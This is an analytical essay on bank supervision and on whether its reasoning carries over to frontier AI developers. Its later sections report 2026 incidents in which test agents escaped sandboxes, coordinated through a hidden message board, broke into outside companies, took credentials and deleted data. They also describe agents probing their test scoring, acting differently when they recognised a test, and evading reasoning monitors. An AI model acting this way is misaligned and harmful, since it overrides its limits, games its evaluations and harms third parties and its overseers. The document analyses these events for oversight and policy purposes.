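The 30% reduction is an invented figure, and no study has measured the actual reduction for profitable banks with weak boards. Measuring the effect of supervision on any bank is difficult because supervisors spend more time on risky banks. In a simple comparison, closely supervised banks would get into more trouble, and a reader might wrongly blame the supervisors.

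Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by comparing banks across the Federal Reserve's twelve districts. Each district office gives most attention to the largest banks in its area. The district boundaries date from 1913 and no longer match where the big banks are, so the fourth-largest bank in one district may be about the same size as the eleventh-largest in another. The researchers matched each top-ranked bank with two similar banks from other districts that were not among the largest there. Their sample covers 1991 to 2014. In the years with records of examiners' time, supervisors spent about twice as many hours on the top-ranked banks as on their matches.

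In the 2019 version of the paper, Hirtle and colleagues reported that bad loans made up about a 25% smaller share of lending at the top-ranked banks than at the matched banks, though the statistical evidence for this was fairly weak. They had stronger evidence that the top-ranked banks' earnings were steadier, varying only 60% as much as those of the matched banks. The top-ranked banks were also no less profitable and grew no more slowly.

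These results suggest that more supervision can reduce risk without much cost to the bank. They do not directly support the 30% figure, because variable earnings are not the same as failure, and failures were too rare in the sample to study. The researchers could not observe what supervisors did with the extra hours, or rule out other differences between the top-ranked banks and their matches, such as how much competition they faced. They suggest that supervision may give a bank's own risk managers more influence, which Bank A's chief risk officer lacks.

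The benefits also came mostly in bad times. *How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2020) reports that the two groups differed more around the recessions of the early 1990s, 2001 and 2008 than in normal years. A supervisor who assessed the work after three calm years might conclude that it had no effect.

A sudden loss of supervisors gives more direct evidence about failure. In 1983 the regional office that supervised savings associations in Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, at short notice and with poor relocation packages. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned, leaving two field supervisors for almost 500 associations. The office moved for better transport links, not because of the associations' condition, so Kandrac and Schlusche could treat the move as a natural experiment in *The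 Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021).

The associations responded by taking more risk. In a 2018 version of the study, Kandrac and Schlusche found that the associations raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by about 7 percentage points, grew faster and used accounting tricks to make their capital look larger. More of them later failed, and the failures cost the insurance fund more, partly because insolvent associations stayed open longer. Commercial banks in the same area, which had a different supervisor, did not show the same changes, so the Texan economy is unlikely to explain them.

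In 1986 the authorities sent in 250 supervisors and examiners from across the country, according to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*. Kandrac and Schlusche reported in an early version of their paper that the additional risk-taking then stopped.

The episode is relevant to governance because of how these offices divided the work. Examiners checked the accounts for technical compliance and could not question the value of an association's assets. Supervisors judged the quality of assets and managers, and pressed boards to correct faults. Nearly all the supervisors left, while most examiners stayed at first. But the move also disrupted examinations, which did not return to their earlier number until 1986, so the effect of losing supervisors is hard to separate from the effect of fewer examinations. The study also compares normal supervision with almost none, at lenders that had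 recently gained permission to make riskier investments. Bank A already has annual examinations, so extra attention would probably help less there.

*The Death of a Regulator*, by Granja and Leuz, offers little support for the fear that strict supervision reduces lending. It studies the 2011 abolition of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. After the office's banks moved to stricter agencies, they increased their small-business lending by roughly 10%, and the increase was concentrated among banks with plenty of capital. Granja and Leuz suggest that the new supervisors made the banks manage their lending better. Banks with little capital might respond differently, since a strict supervisor may force them to admit losses they cannot afford.

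Delis and colleagues studied a harsher measure, public enforcement actions, and found that banks took less risk after them, according to a review on Liberty Street Economics. These actions usually follow serious faults, so they may work less well, or do more harm, at a bank whose main fault is a passive board.

### Wells Fargo's seven-year cap

Wells Fargo shows how hard it can be to end a severe measure. The Federal Reserve acted after the bank had already harmed its customers, so this was not early intervention. Staff under pressure to meet sales targets had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and other scandals followed. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. In its announcement, *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018),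 it criticised the bank for pursuing growth without managing all its main risks. The bank also agreed to replace four directors.

Before the cap could be lifted, the order required Wells Fargo to write acceptable plans for improving its board's oversight and its risk management, "adopt and implement" them, and pay for an independent review, due by 30 September 2018. In a statement on the day of the order, Wells Fargo (2018) said it was confident that it would meet the requirements. Schroeder and LaCapra (2018), in *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*, reported for Reuters that the bank expected the cap to reduce that year's profit by $300 million to $400 million.

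The cap stayed until 2025. In *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*, Levitt reported for Bloomberg an estimate that it had cost the bank roughly $36 billion in profits by February of that year. An earlier estimate, in InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard*, put the loss at about $4 billion by August 2020. If both are about right, the bank lost about $7 billion a year after that, many times what it had expected to lose in the first year. A cap costs a bank more as the bank falls further below the size it would otherwise have reached, so the case for keeping the cap needs to be stronger in the seventh year than in the first.

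Several facts support the view that the cap lasted too long. Levitt found that people inside the Federal Reserve had not expected it to last so many years and had mainly wanted the bank's undivided attention. Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, thought the cap was appropriate but was surprised by how long it lasted. The bank and the regulator spent months working out what "adopt and implement" meant, although lifting the cap depended on those words.

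The cap also affected small businesses that had done nothing wrong. When the government offered them emergency loans in 2020, Wells Fargo calculated that it could lend only $10 billion under the cap. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to exempt these loans, but the bank had arranged only about $120 million of them by the time the programme's first $349 billion ran out.

The $36 billion figure overstates the cost to society, however. It is based on the assumption that Wells Fargo would have grown in line with its main rivals, and it leaves out what those rivals gained. Their assets grew by between 18.5% and 141.8% during the cap, according to Risk.net's *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*. Many customers whom Wells Fargo could not serve presumably went to another bank. The cap also did not always constrain Wells Fargo. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will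 Cause Pain, Eventually* reported that, more than five years into the cap, chief executive Charlie Scharf told a conference it was not then a material limitation because of weak loan demand and deposit trends.

The bank was responsible for much of the delay. Scharf arrived about two years after the order and, according to Levitt, was repeatedly shocked by what he found. At one branch, a manager investigating a customer's complaint found a pile of unopened deposit bags in a closet. The bank had thousands of processes to check for similar gaps. Senator Elizabeth Warren opposed lifting the cap, arguing that the bank was still misbehaving and citing five violations of money-laundering rules in ten years. If the cap had expired automatically after two years, the managers could have waited for it to end without fixing the problems.

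The cap probably lasted longer than it needed to, but outsiders cannot tell by how much because the Federal Reserve kept its assessments confidential. An agency that imposes such an expensive measure should at least have to decide on fixed dates whether to continue it, and give its reasons if it does. The Federal Reserve could also have let the bank grow a little as it completed each part of the work. Australia's regulator did something similar when it halved Commonwealth Bank's extra capital requirement before removing the rest.

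The Federal Reserve eventually released the bank in a more sensible way, letting it grow again once the repairs were in place while still requiring it to prove that they worked. The *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order Issued Upon Consent* lifted the cap from 30 May 2025 because Wells Fargo had put its plans into effect and completed the first independent review. The Federal Reserve (2025) had also assessed the bank's governance itself rather than relying only on the reviewers. The rest of the order stayed in force until March 2026, when the Federal Reserve (2026) accepted that the improvements had made the risk programme effective and that the bank had completed a second review.

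### What should end close supervision

The letter that begins close supervision should state the conditions for release in words that both sides understand. "Improve board oversight" would give Bank A the same trouble that "adopt and implement" gave Wells Fargo. A better condition would require directors to see every loss estimate behind a proposal to raise a limit, together with any objection from the chief risk officer. Both the examiner and the bank can check whether this condition has been met, and it doesn't dictate the limit itself.

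The supervisor should then test the repairs in use. A supervisor learns little from a new rule about loss estimates until someone proposes a higher limit and the estimates make it harder to justify. The examiner could wait until the board has made several such decisions, then check three at random, without warning. If one of the three went to the board with an estimate missing, the rule is not yet working, however well it is written.

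Evidence from a stressed period would be better still, but a bank might have to wait many years for a recession before it could be released. The supervisor can run an exercise instead. It might give Bank A's managers two days' notice of an imaginary property slump and have them obtain real quotes for selling a small part of the loan book. This would be less convincing than surviving a real slump, since nobody's job is at risk, but it would expose a plan that depends on nonexistent buyers.

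The letter also needs a review date, perhaps 18 months away, to allow time for enough decisions. On that date the supervisor should either return the bank to ordinary supervision or explain in writing which condition it has not met and what evidence would satisfy it. The measures should not expire automatically, because that would reward a board for waiting. The review would make the supervisor justify imposing them for another year, when they would otherwise continue by default.

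More profitable years in benign conditions should not be enough for release, since weak banks survive such years too. The bank's results during this time may also be partly due to the supervision. Under the same assumptions as before, the probability that Bank A is weak would change after an adverse examination as follows.

| What happens next | Probability that Bank A is weak |
|---|---|
| Three more profitable, benign years | 62% |
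| Bank A survives a year of stress | 52% |
| A clean follow-up examination | 41% |
| A year of stress and a clean examination | 32% |
| Two independent clean examinations | 23% |

Only the last two rows fall below the one-third threshold. Surviving a year of stress is weaker evidence here than it was in Bank A's earlier record, because close supervision would help a weak bank survive. In the second row, a weak bank has a 35% chance of failing in a stress year, not 50%.

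The table treats governance as fixed, but the measures are meant to improve it. If Bank A replaces its chairman and starts refusing some requests for higher limits, the old adverse result is weaker evidence about the present board, and a supervisor could reasonably release the bank sooner than the table implies. A bank might also learn to pass the examination without improving, so the examiner should review different decisions each time.

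An examination that can raise a supervisor's suspicion of a board must also be able to lower it. Before the examination, the probability of weakness was 41%. There was a 46% chance of an adverse result, which would raise the probability to 62%, and a 54% chance of a clean one, which would lower it to 23%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 0.46 × 62% + 0.54 × 23%, or 41% again. A supervisor is therefore inconsistent to treat an adverse result as proof that the board is weak and a clean one as proof only that the board has learned to hide its weakness. Under that reasoning, the examination also cannot help the bank whatever it finds. If a clean result would not change the supervisor's estimate, an adverse one should not change it either, and the supervisor has no basis for using it against the bank.

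Close supervision that continues regardless of the evidence is also unjustified on practical grounds. It would cost $50 million every year, including at the strong banks that examiners had flagged by mistake. A weak board would have little reason to fix anything, since the supervisor would treat it the same way afterwards.

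## Whether the reasoning applies to AI developers

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. As with Bank A, nobody has attributed a catastrophe to any of them, and outsiders know little about how their directors and managers weigh risk. But the resemblance has weakened since the start of 2026, because all four companies have admitted that models under test broke into other organisations' computers.

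### The incidents of 2026

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can break into computer systems so they can decide what safeguards it needs. The model works as an agent, taking actions on a computer without a person approving each one. It is supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that usually has no internet access. Developers switch off some safeguards for these tests to measure everything the model can do.

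In July, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had tasks they could not solve honestly. They were supposed to work alone, but they found a way to leave messages for one another and then to reach the internet. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. No person had told them to do this. The investigators think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked.

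The other three developers had all hired the same outside firm, Irregular, whose test environments had an internet connection that should have been closed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how one model broke into a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Another model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. Google's Gemini broke into three companies using passwords it had guessed or found online, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). Meta confirmed its own incident to Fortune (2026). It said its model had exploited a weakness in an outside service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta would not disclose more about what the model did, according to an NPR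 broadcast on WUWM's website (2026).

| Developer | What its models entered | How the developer found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and two other outside services, in July | Its own security alert, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended |
| Anthropic | Several organisations, in four incidents, the earliest in January | It searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Google | Three companies, in May | Irregular told it in late July |
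| Meta | One outside service | Irregular says it told all the developers concerned in late July |

### Which results are still acceptable

None of the companies has described damage from these incidents on the scale of a bank failure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

But the developers can no longer claim that their models have never harmed outsiders. OpenAI's agents took passwords and private code from Hugging Face. One of Anthropic's models downloaded users' data and deleted records at a company that had no part in the test. The developers now look more like Commonwealth Bank of Australia than Bank A. Nobody doubted Commonwealth Bank's solvency, but its breaches of the law were reason enough to investigate. Even a supervisor who looked only at results would want to examine the developers.

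That supervisor would have seen no reason to do so on 1 May. By then one of Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems, but the company did not discover this until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed the break-in, and Anthropic found it only because it was assembling more records for METR. When Anthropic first contacted the organisations its models had entered, the two it could reach had not noticed anything. In a letter, the Office of Representative Casar complained that the company had given no indication in its answers that its own systems would ever have caught the breaches.

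A clean record is weaker evidence about an AI developer than about a bank. A bank's bad loans eventually appear in audited accounts, but a developer's break-ins enter its record only if somebody searches for them and then tells the public. The less a developer searches, the weaker the evidence from its clean record.

Some faults may never show up in results. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that those filters did not run on 133 million conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The control was missing whether or not anyone tried to exploit the gap.

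Google defended its record by pointing to the outcome. It told reporters that the break-ins had not warranted disclosure because Gemini did no damage and stopped when it identified the companies as real. Stopping was certainly better than carrying on, but three cases are too few to show that Gemini stops reliably. A model that stopped only half the time would still stop in all three one time in eight. One of Anthropic's models also stopped when it identified a real target, but when the company reran it from earlier points in the same test, it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic now thinks that the original result may have been lucky. Google may have better evidence about Gemini than these three cases.

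### The decisions people made

A model's behaviour is distinct from the company's governance but provides evidence about it. To assess judgement in governance, an examiner would look at what people at the company knew and decided. OpenAI has published enough dates to show where such an examination could start.

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
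- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test who were using the message board, and the people on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the service that supplied the agents with software. They took it offline and spent two days closing the gaps they knew about.
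- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests. Agents had built a new message board by the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

The leaders who handled the July alarm did not understand why the message board mattered, though colleagues had seen it more than five weeks earlier. Something similar happened at Bank A, where the chief risk officer's letter never reached the directors. An examiner could have found the gap on 6 July by asking who had seen what, without knowing that an attack was coming.

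It is harder to say whether restarting the tests was a bad decision. Staff had revoked the agents' passwords and blocked the routes they knew of, and anyone who knows what happened next will tend to judge them harshly. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs. It has told staff to pause any activity that sets off one of the most severe alarms unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule addresses the mistake of 27 June quite directly, though staff still have to recognise which alarms are severe.

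Anthropic's decisions were mixed too. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that by the spring the company was creating training exercises for its models faster than it could check them. In April, before anyone there knew of a break-in, the company stopped all changes to the exercises for about a month and withdrew more than 10% of them until it had fixed them. A supervisor should count that in its favour. Yet reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about bad exercises as false alarms, and nobody applied the same care to tests run by outside firms.

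METR investigated what the agents did and why, but not OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, so its work does not establish how well OpenAI's managers decided. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information, although METR's staff reported that nothing important to their conclusions went unmentioned. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, including whether a developer's planned fixes would work. The Alabama attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and that inquiry may cover the managers' decisions.

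### Where the case is stronger than for banks

Bank supervision rests partly on the harm that a bank's failure does to people other than its owners. AI developers can harm outsiders more directly. Hugging Face, for example, had not lent OpenAI money or agreed to take part in its test. A company's assets also limit what it can pay. If a developer worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most a tenth of the loss, so they have too little reason to prevent it. The owners of a bank with insured depositors also have too little reason to prevent losses, but the size of the bank's balance sheet roughly limits how large those losses can be. Nobody knows the limit for an AI model that can attack thousands of systems.

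A developer's record also goes out of date faster than a bank's, because a developer replaces its main product every few months. Anthropic simulated parts of the 2026 incidents and tested several models on one of them. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. A supervisor who had estimated the newer models' behaviour from Mythos 5's, or the reverse, would have been badly wrong. Ordinary testing before release had not alerted Anthropic to misconduct this severe.

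An AI developer's habits last longer than any one model. The people who decide which tests to run and when to stop them will probably decide this for the next model too. This is the best reason to examine a developer's process. It applies less strongly to banks, because their old loans stay on the books and can be inspected.

A supervisor can learn less from years of trouble-free use than one might expect from the number of users. ChatGPT users get a model with instructions and filters that the July tests lacked. OpenAI found afterwards that its normal instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure in the same test. Millions of good conversations are therefore evidence of how the model handles ordinary requests with its safeguards on. A supervisor can use them to assess common faults, such as wrong answers, but can infer little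 from them about what happens when a model has no safeguards or when many agents cooperate.

The July agents misbehaved under the stress of very difficult tasks. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the attack, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A bank supervisor has to wait for a recession to see how a bank behaves under stress, but a developer can give a model an impossible task at any time, as Anthropic has begun to do in its testing before release. A developer can also rerun a model's decision hundreds of times with one fact changed, which a bank examiner cannot do with a board of directors.

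This should make AI models much easier to assess than bankers, but models may behave differently when they recognize a test. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The company is cautious about how far such results apply to the real world. Bank supervisors face a similar problem with directors who behave well while a supervisor is in the room. Even a perfect test of a model would not show whether managers would act on a bad result.

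### Where the case is weaker

AI development has few accepted standards of prudence like those American bank examiners can appeal to. Before July, an examiner who compared Anthropic's tests with Google's and Meta's would have found the same contractor and the same open connection, and might have concluded that nothing was unusual. Standards are now appearing. Anthropic asks its outside testers to check that the sandbox is sealed before every test, state in the instructions what is off limits, confirm that the task can be solved, and watch the test as it runs. These requests are sensible, but a single company wrote them a month after disclosing its own failures, and it is too early to know how well they work.

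AI developers' safeguards may also fail in ways that are hard to predict. OpenAI believes its monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes as it works, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if they had been running. Anthropic tested its new monitors of the same general kind on its own incidents. They missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Another new Anthropic system, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. An examiner who required only "monitoring" would have accepted either system.

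There is much less evidence that governance predicts later harm for AI developers than for banks. Researchers have decades of CAMELS ratings for thousands of banks, but no comparable studies link a frontier developer's governance to the harm it later causes, and there are only a handful of developers to study. Suppose researchers graded ten developers, five of them weakly governed, and that each weakly governed developer had a 5% chance of causing a disaster each year, compared with 0.5% for each of the others. After ten years, the researchers could expect about 2.5 disasters among the weakly governed developers and 0.25 among the others. They would have too few cases to be confident that the two groups differed, and the public would already have suffered the disasters.

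Counting smaller incidents would be quicker, but at present the count depends on how hard each company looks. Anthropic eventually ran a broad search of about 481 million records, many of which had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A company that searched none would report fewer incidents and appear better governed. Someone who correlated governance grades with the incidents disclosed so far could easily and mistakenly conclude that diligence leads to more incidents.

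Few people could do the examining, either. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 long records of what individual agents had done. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR has now agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents as well, for eight weeks at first. Its staff take no payment for such assessments, but they did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They also acknowledge that they need good relations with developers, and that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for disclosing this. Bank examiners don't have to worry about being invited back, because they have the legal power to enter.

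A developer has no equivalent of a bank's capital, which protects depositors even when a supervisor has misjudged the managers. Money may compensate Hugging Face, but it will not undo an attack on a hospital. The nearest substitute is probably a second, independent safeguard, and Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one, the setup of the test environment. But nobody can yet say how much protection a second safeguard adds, though they can for a dollar of capital, and two safeguards may fail for the same reason. Without dependable protection like capital, good judgement at a developer matters more, and a supervisor's mistakes about that judgement do more harm.

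Supervising AI developers on a bank's timetable would be too slow. The break-in at Hugging Face came sixty days after the first note on the agents' message board and two weeks after the June alarm, so an annual examination would probably have missed the whole episode. Examiners could still have asked in advance who had the authority to stop a test.

Finally, supervision may protect the companies it is meant to restrain by keeping out new competitors. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work this year. A new company with 30 employees could not do anything similar, and might never enter the market if a supervisor expected it to. Examining a few large developers would also miss some of the danger, since OpenAI expects that many other models, including ones that anyone can download, will soon have comparable abilities. Supervisors can reach nearly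 every bank because a bank needs a licence and usually deposit insurance, but they have no similar power over everyone who can download a model.

### Rival proposals

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the developer as a company. Their rules would apply based on facts about the business, such as how much it spends on AI research, rather than how much computing power went into one model. The July attack supports them on one point, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that was mainly responsible, and rules that took effect only at release would not have covered it. A high spending threshold would also exempt small companies. But a regulator would still have to decide whether to apply fixed rules, outcome-based oversight or close supervision to the companies covered.

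The legal scholar Peter Wills argues for supervising frontier developers. Supervision's advantage over fixed rules is that officials can see confidential information and adapt their questions. A curious examiner might have asked about a message board hidden in a software service, which no rule written in 2025 would have mentioned. But supervisors with the same discretion had 31 open findings at Silicon Valley Bank, only one of which was about interest-rate risk. A new agency with inexperienced staff could easily do worse.

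*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that third parties rigorously assess AI companies' safety and security practices. Auditors would be quicker to assemble than a new government agency. However, an auditor can usually only report a fault, and somebody else has to make the company correct it. The proposal's contributors come from more than 25 organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which already test AI models, and UL Solutions, which certifies products. They know the work well, but some of them might expect more paid work if the proposal is adopted.

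Other people would rather make developers pay for the harm they cause. This would leave managers free to choose their own methods and spare careful companies from examiners. It should work reasonably well for a victim like Hugging Face, which noticed the attack and soon learned who was responsible. It would have done nothing for the organisations that did not know Anthropic's model had been in their systems, at least until Anthropic told them. It also deters too little when the damage could exceed the company's assets. As a partial answer, the law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested awarding extra damages when a developer causes a small harm in circumstances that could have produced an enormous one. Courts would then have to estimate how close a case had come to disaster, which is much the same judgement a supervisor would make, but they would do so only after some harm had occurred.

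Regulators could also write rules against specific hazards. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) argued that the government should set standards for testing, containment and disclosure before a worse incident. By Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning, fixed rules suit similar firms doing something well understood, and sealing a test environment comes fairly close to that. A rule requiring someone to check the connection before every test would probably have prevented the incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta. It would not have prevented the one at OpenAI, because the company had tested its sandbox and the agents got out through weaknesses that nobody knew about.

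Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, wants companies to set their own pace and pause if they feel a product will not be safe, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing*. The idea is not absurd, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work this summer, at considerable cost. But a company with poor judgement about risk will probably also have poor judgement about when to pause, and OpenAI's staff also had a chance to pause on 27 June.

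### Which parts carry over

The argument about records applies almost completely to AI developers. A developer that has caused no catastrophe has shown little about how it would cope with a more capable model or a determined criminal, and its record may be clean partly because nobody has looked for problems. The method of examination also applies. An examiner can reconstruct a decision to resume testing from dated messages, just as she can reconstruct a bank's decision to raise a lending limit, and the computer records will usually be more complete than a board's minutes.

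There is not yet good evidence that poor governance at an AI developer predicts disaster. The claim is plausible, and it fits the 2026 incidents, in which people mishandled the warnings they had. But investigators studied these companies because something had gone wrong, and well-run companies mishandle warnings too. In a better test, outsiders would first grade each developer's practices. A second team that had not seen the grades would then search every developer's records equally hard for near misses. If the poorly graded companies had clearly more near misses per thousand tests, examiners would have some evidence that their grades were meaningful. The test would take a year or two rather than decades, but it would need access that the companies currently grant only by agreement. It would not show whether near misses predict disasters.

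The calculation used for Bank A is less helpful here than it looks. If close supervision of a developer cost $100 million a year and a disaster would cost outsiders $1 trillion, supervision would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of disaster by 0.01 percentage points. No study could detect such a small reduction, and the same calculation would justify almost any measure that somebody claimed was slightly useful, even if it was useless. A regulator would need some independent reason to think a measure works.

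Waiting for better evidence is risky, especially if a serious failure comes before many more small ones. One of the investigators of the July attack, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. Nobody can know whether it will be, but the possibility is a good argument for measures that take little effort and are easy to reverse. Asking a developer to explain why it restarted a test takes little effort, so little is lost if the answer turns out to be excellent. Stopping it from training new models could cost billions, and a poor governance grade alone is not yet good enough evidence to justify that.

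## How to supervise an AI developer under the rules of 2026

Asking a developer to explain a decision takes little effort, but the developer can ignore the request unless whoever asks has the power to compel an answer. The European Commission has had that power over the companies that develop the most advanced models since August 2026. California can penalise a large developer for hiding its safety policy, lying about it or failing to follow it, but not for having a poor policy. The US federal government has only a one-page promise to rely on.

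### What Europe can examine

The European Union's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models and places extra duties on those whose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm. *Article 55* (activeMind.legal's copy) requires these providers to assess and reduce those risks, secure their models against attackers and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing these duties on 2 August, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

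The powers escalate, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

1. The Office asks for documents and information.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model or have independent experts do so.
3. The Commission can request changes and, in the extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

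The European Commission's testing power is unusually intrusive. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), testers can get every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and the Commission can make the developer switch off logs that would show what the testers are doing. With this access, testers could study a model without the filters that protect ordinary users. The developers were running their models without those filters when the 2026 break-ins happened.

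The Office can test a model without waiting for an incident. *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, also lets the Office begin with a dialogue about a company's internal testing, safeguards and procedures. A suspicion of weak judgement is therefore enough for the Office to start asking questions, and it could lead to a test. The Commission needs more than suspicion to compel a company to change something. *Article 93* lets it request measures to make a company meet its basic duties, or to reduce a risk about which an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only after a preliminary finding that the company has broken the Act.

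These powers mostly concern a developer's models rather than its management. A developer whose directors never question their staff could pass an evaluation if its current model happened to behave well.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. Some requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about their break-ins, but the Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).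 By November the Commission was asking them how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Constantin cites lawyers who think the Act's research exemption excludes testing. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Nobody has settled this. If the lawyers are right, the Commission's powers are weakest during testing, which is when all the break-ins happened.

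The Office also has few staff. Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk summarises an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asking the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), comes closer to covering governance than the Act does. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on that chapter, has sections on who is responsible for risk, whether they have enough resources and how the company promotes a healthy risk culture. But developers may show compliance in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's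 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes, so departing from the code is not in itself an offence.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta still had not as of May 2026. Christoph reports that signatories can expect more trust and non-signatories more requests for information. Signing justifies only a little extra trust, because it requires almost nothing of a company on the day it signs.

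### American states and the White House

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A company that fails to follow its own framework violates the law, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A poor decision that complies with the framework is not a violation. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since they cannot easily breach a promise to take "appropriate" measures. The law partly addresses this by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

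SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but most kinds of incident count only if they cause death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model quietly copying files from a stranger's server might not count as a critical safety incident.

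New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar frameworks and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Its new oversight office sits in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, so New York's examiners may bring experience of boards like Bank A's and a tendency to focus on missing certificates. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028.

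President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements. The signatories promise internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The controls are supposed to stop models from hacking into systems unintentionally. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that no government appoints the auditor and that the accord sets no common method of testing.

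| Instrument | Legal force in December 2026 | What triggers action | Is weak judgement alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding and enforceable | Mainly process: missing information, a suspected risk or a breached duty. Serious incidents also trigger a duty to report | Enough for questions and perhaps a test, not for compulsory changes |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way of complying with the Act | Process | No |
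| California SB 53 | Binding | Process (a missing, false or ignored framework) and results (an unreported incident) | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Process and results, much as in California | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Process | Probably not, though an auditor might record it |
| White House Accord | Promise | Process | No authority can act, but the company's own board can |

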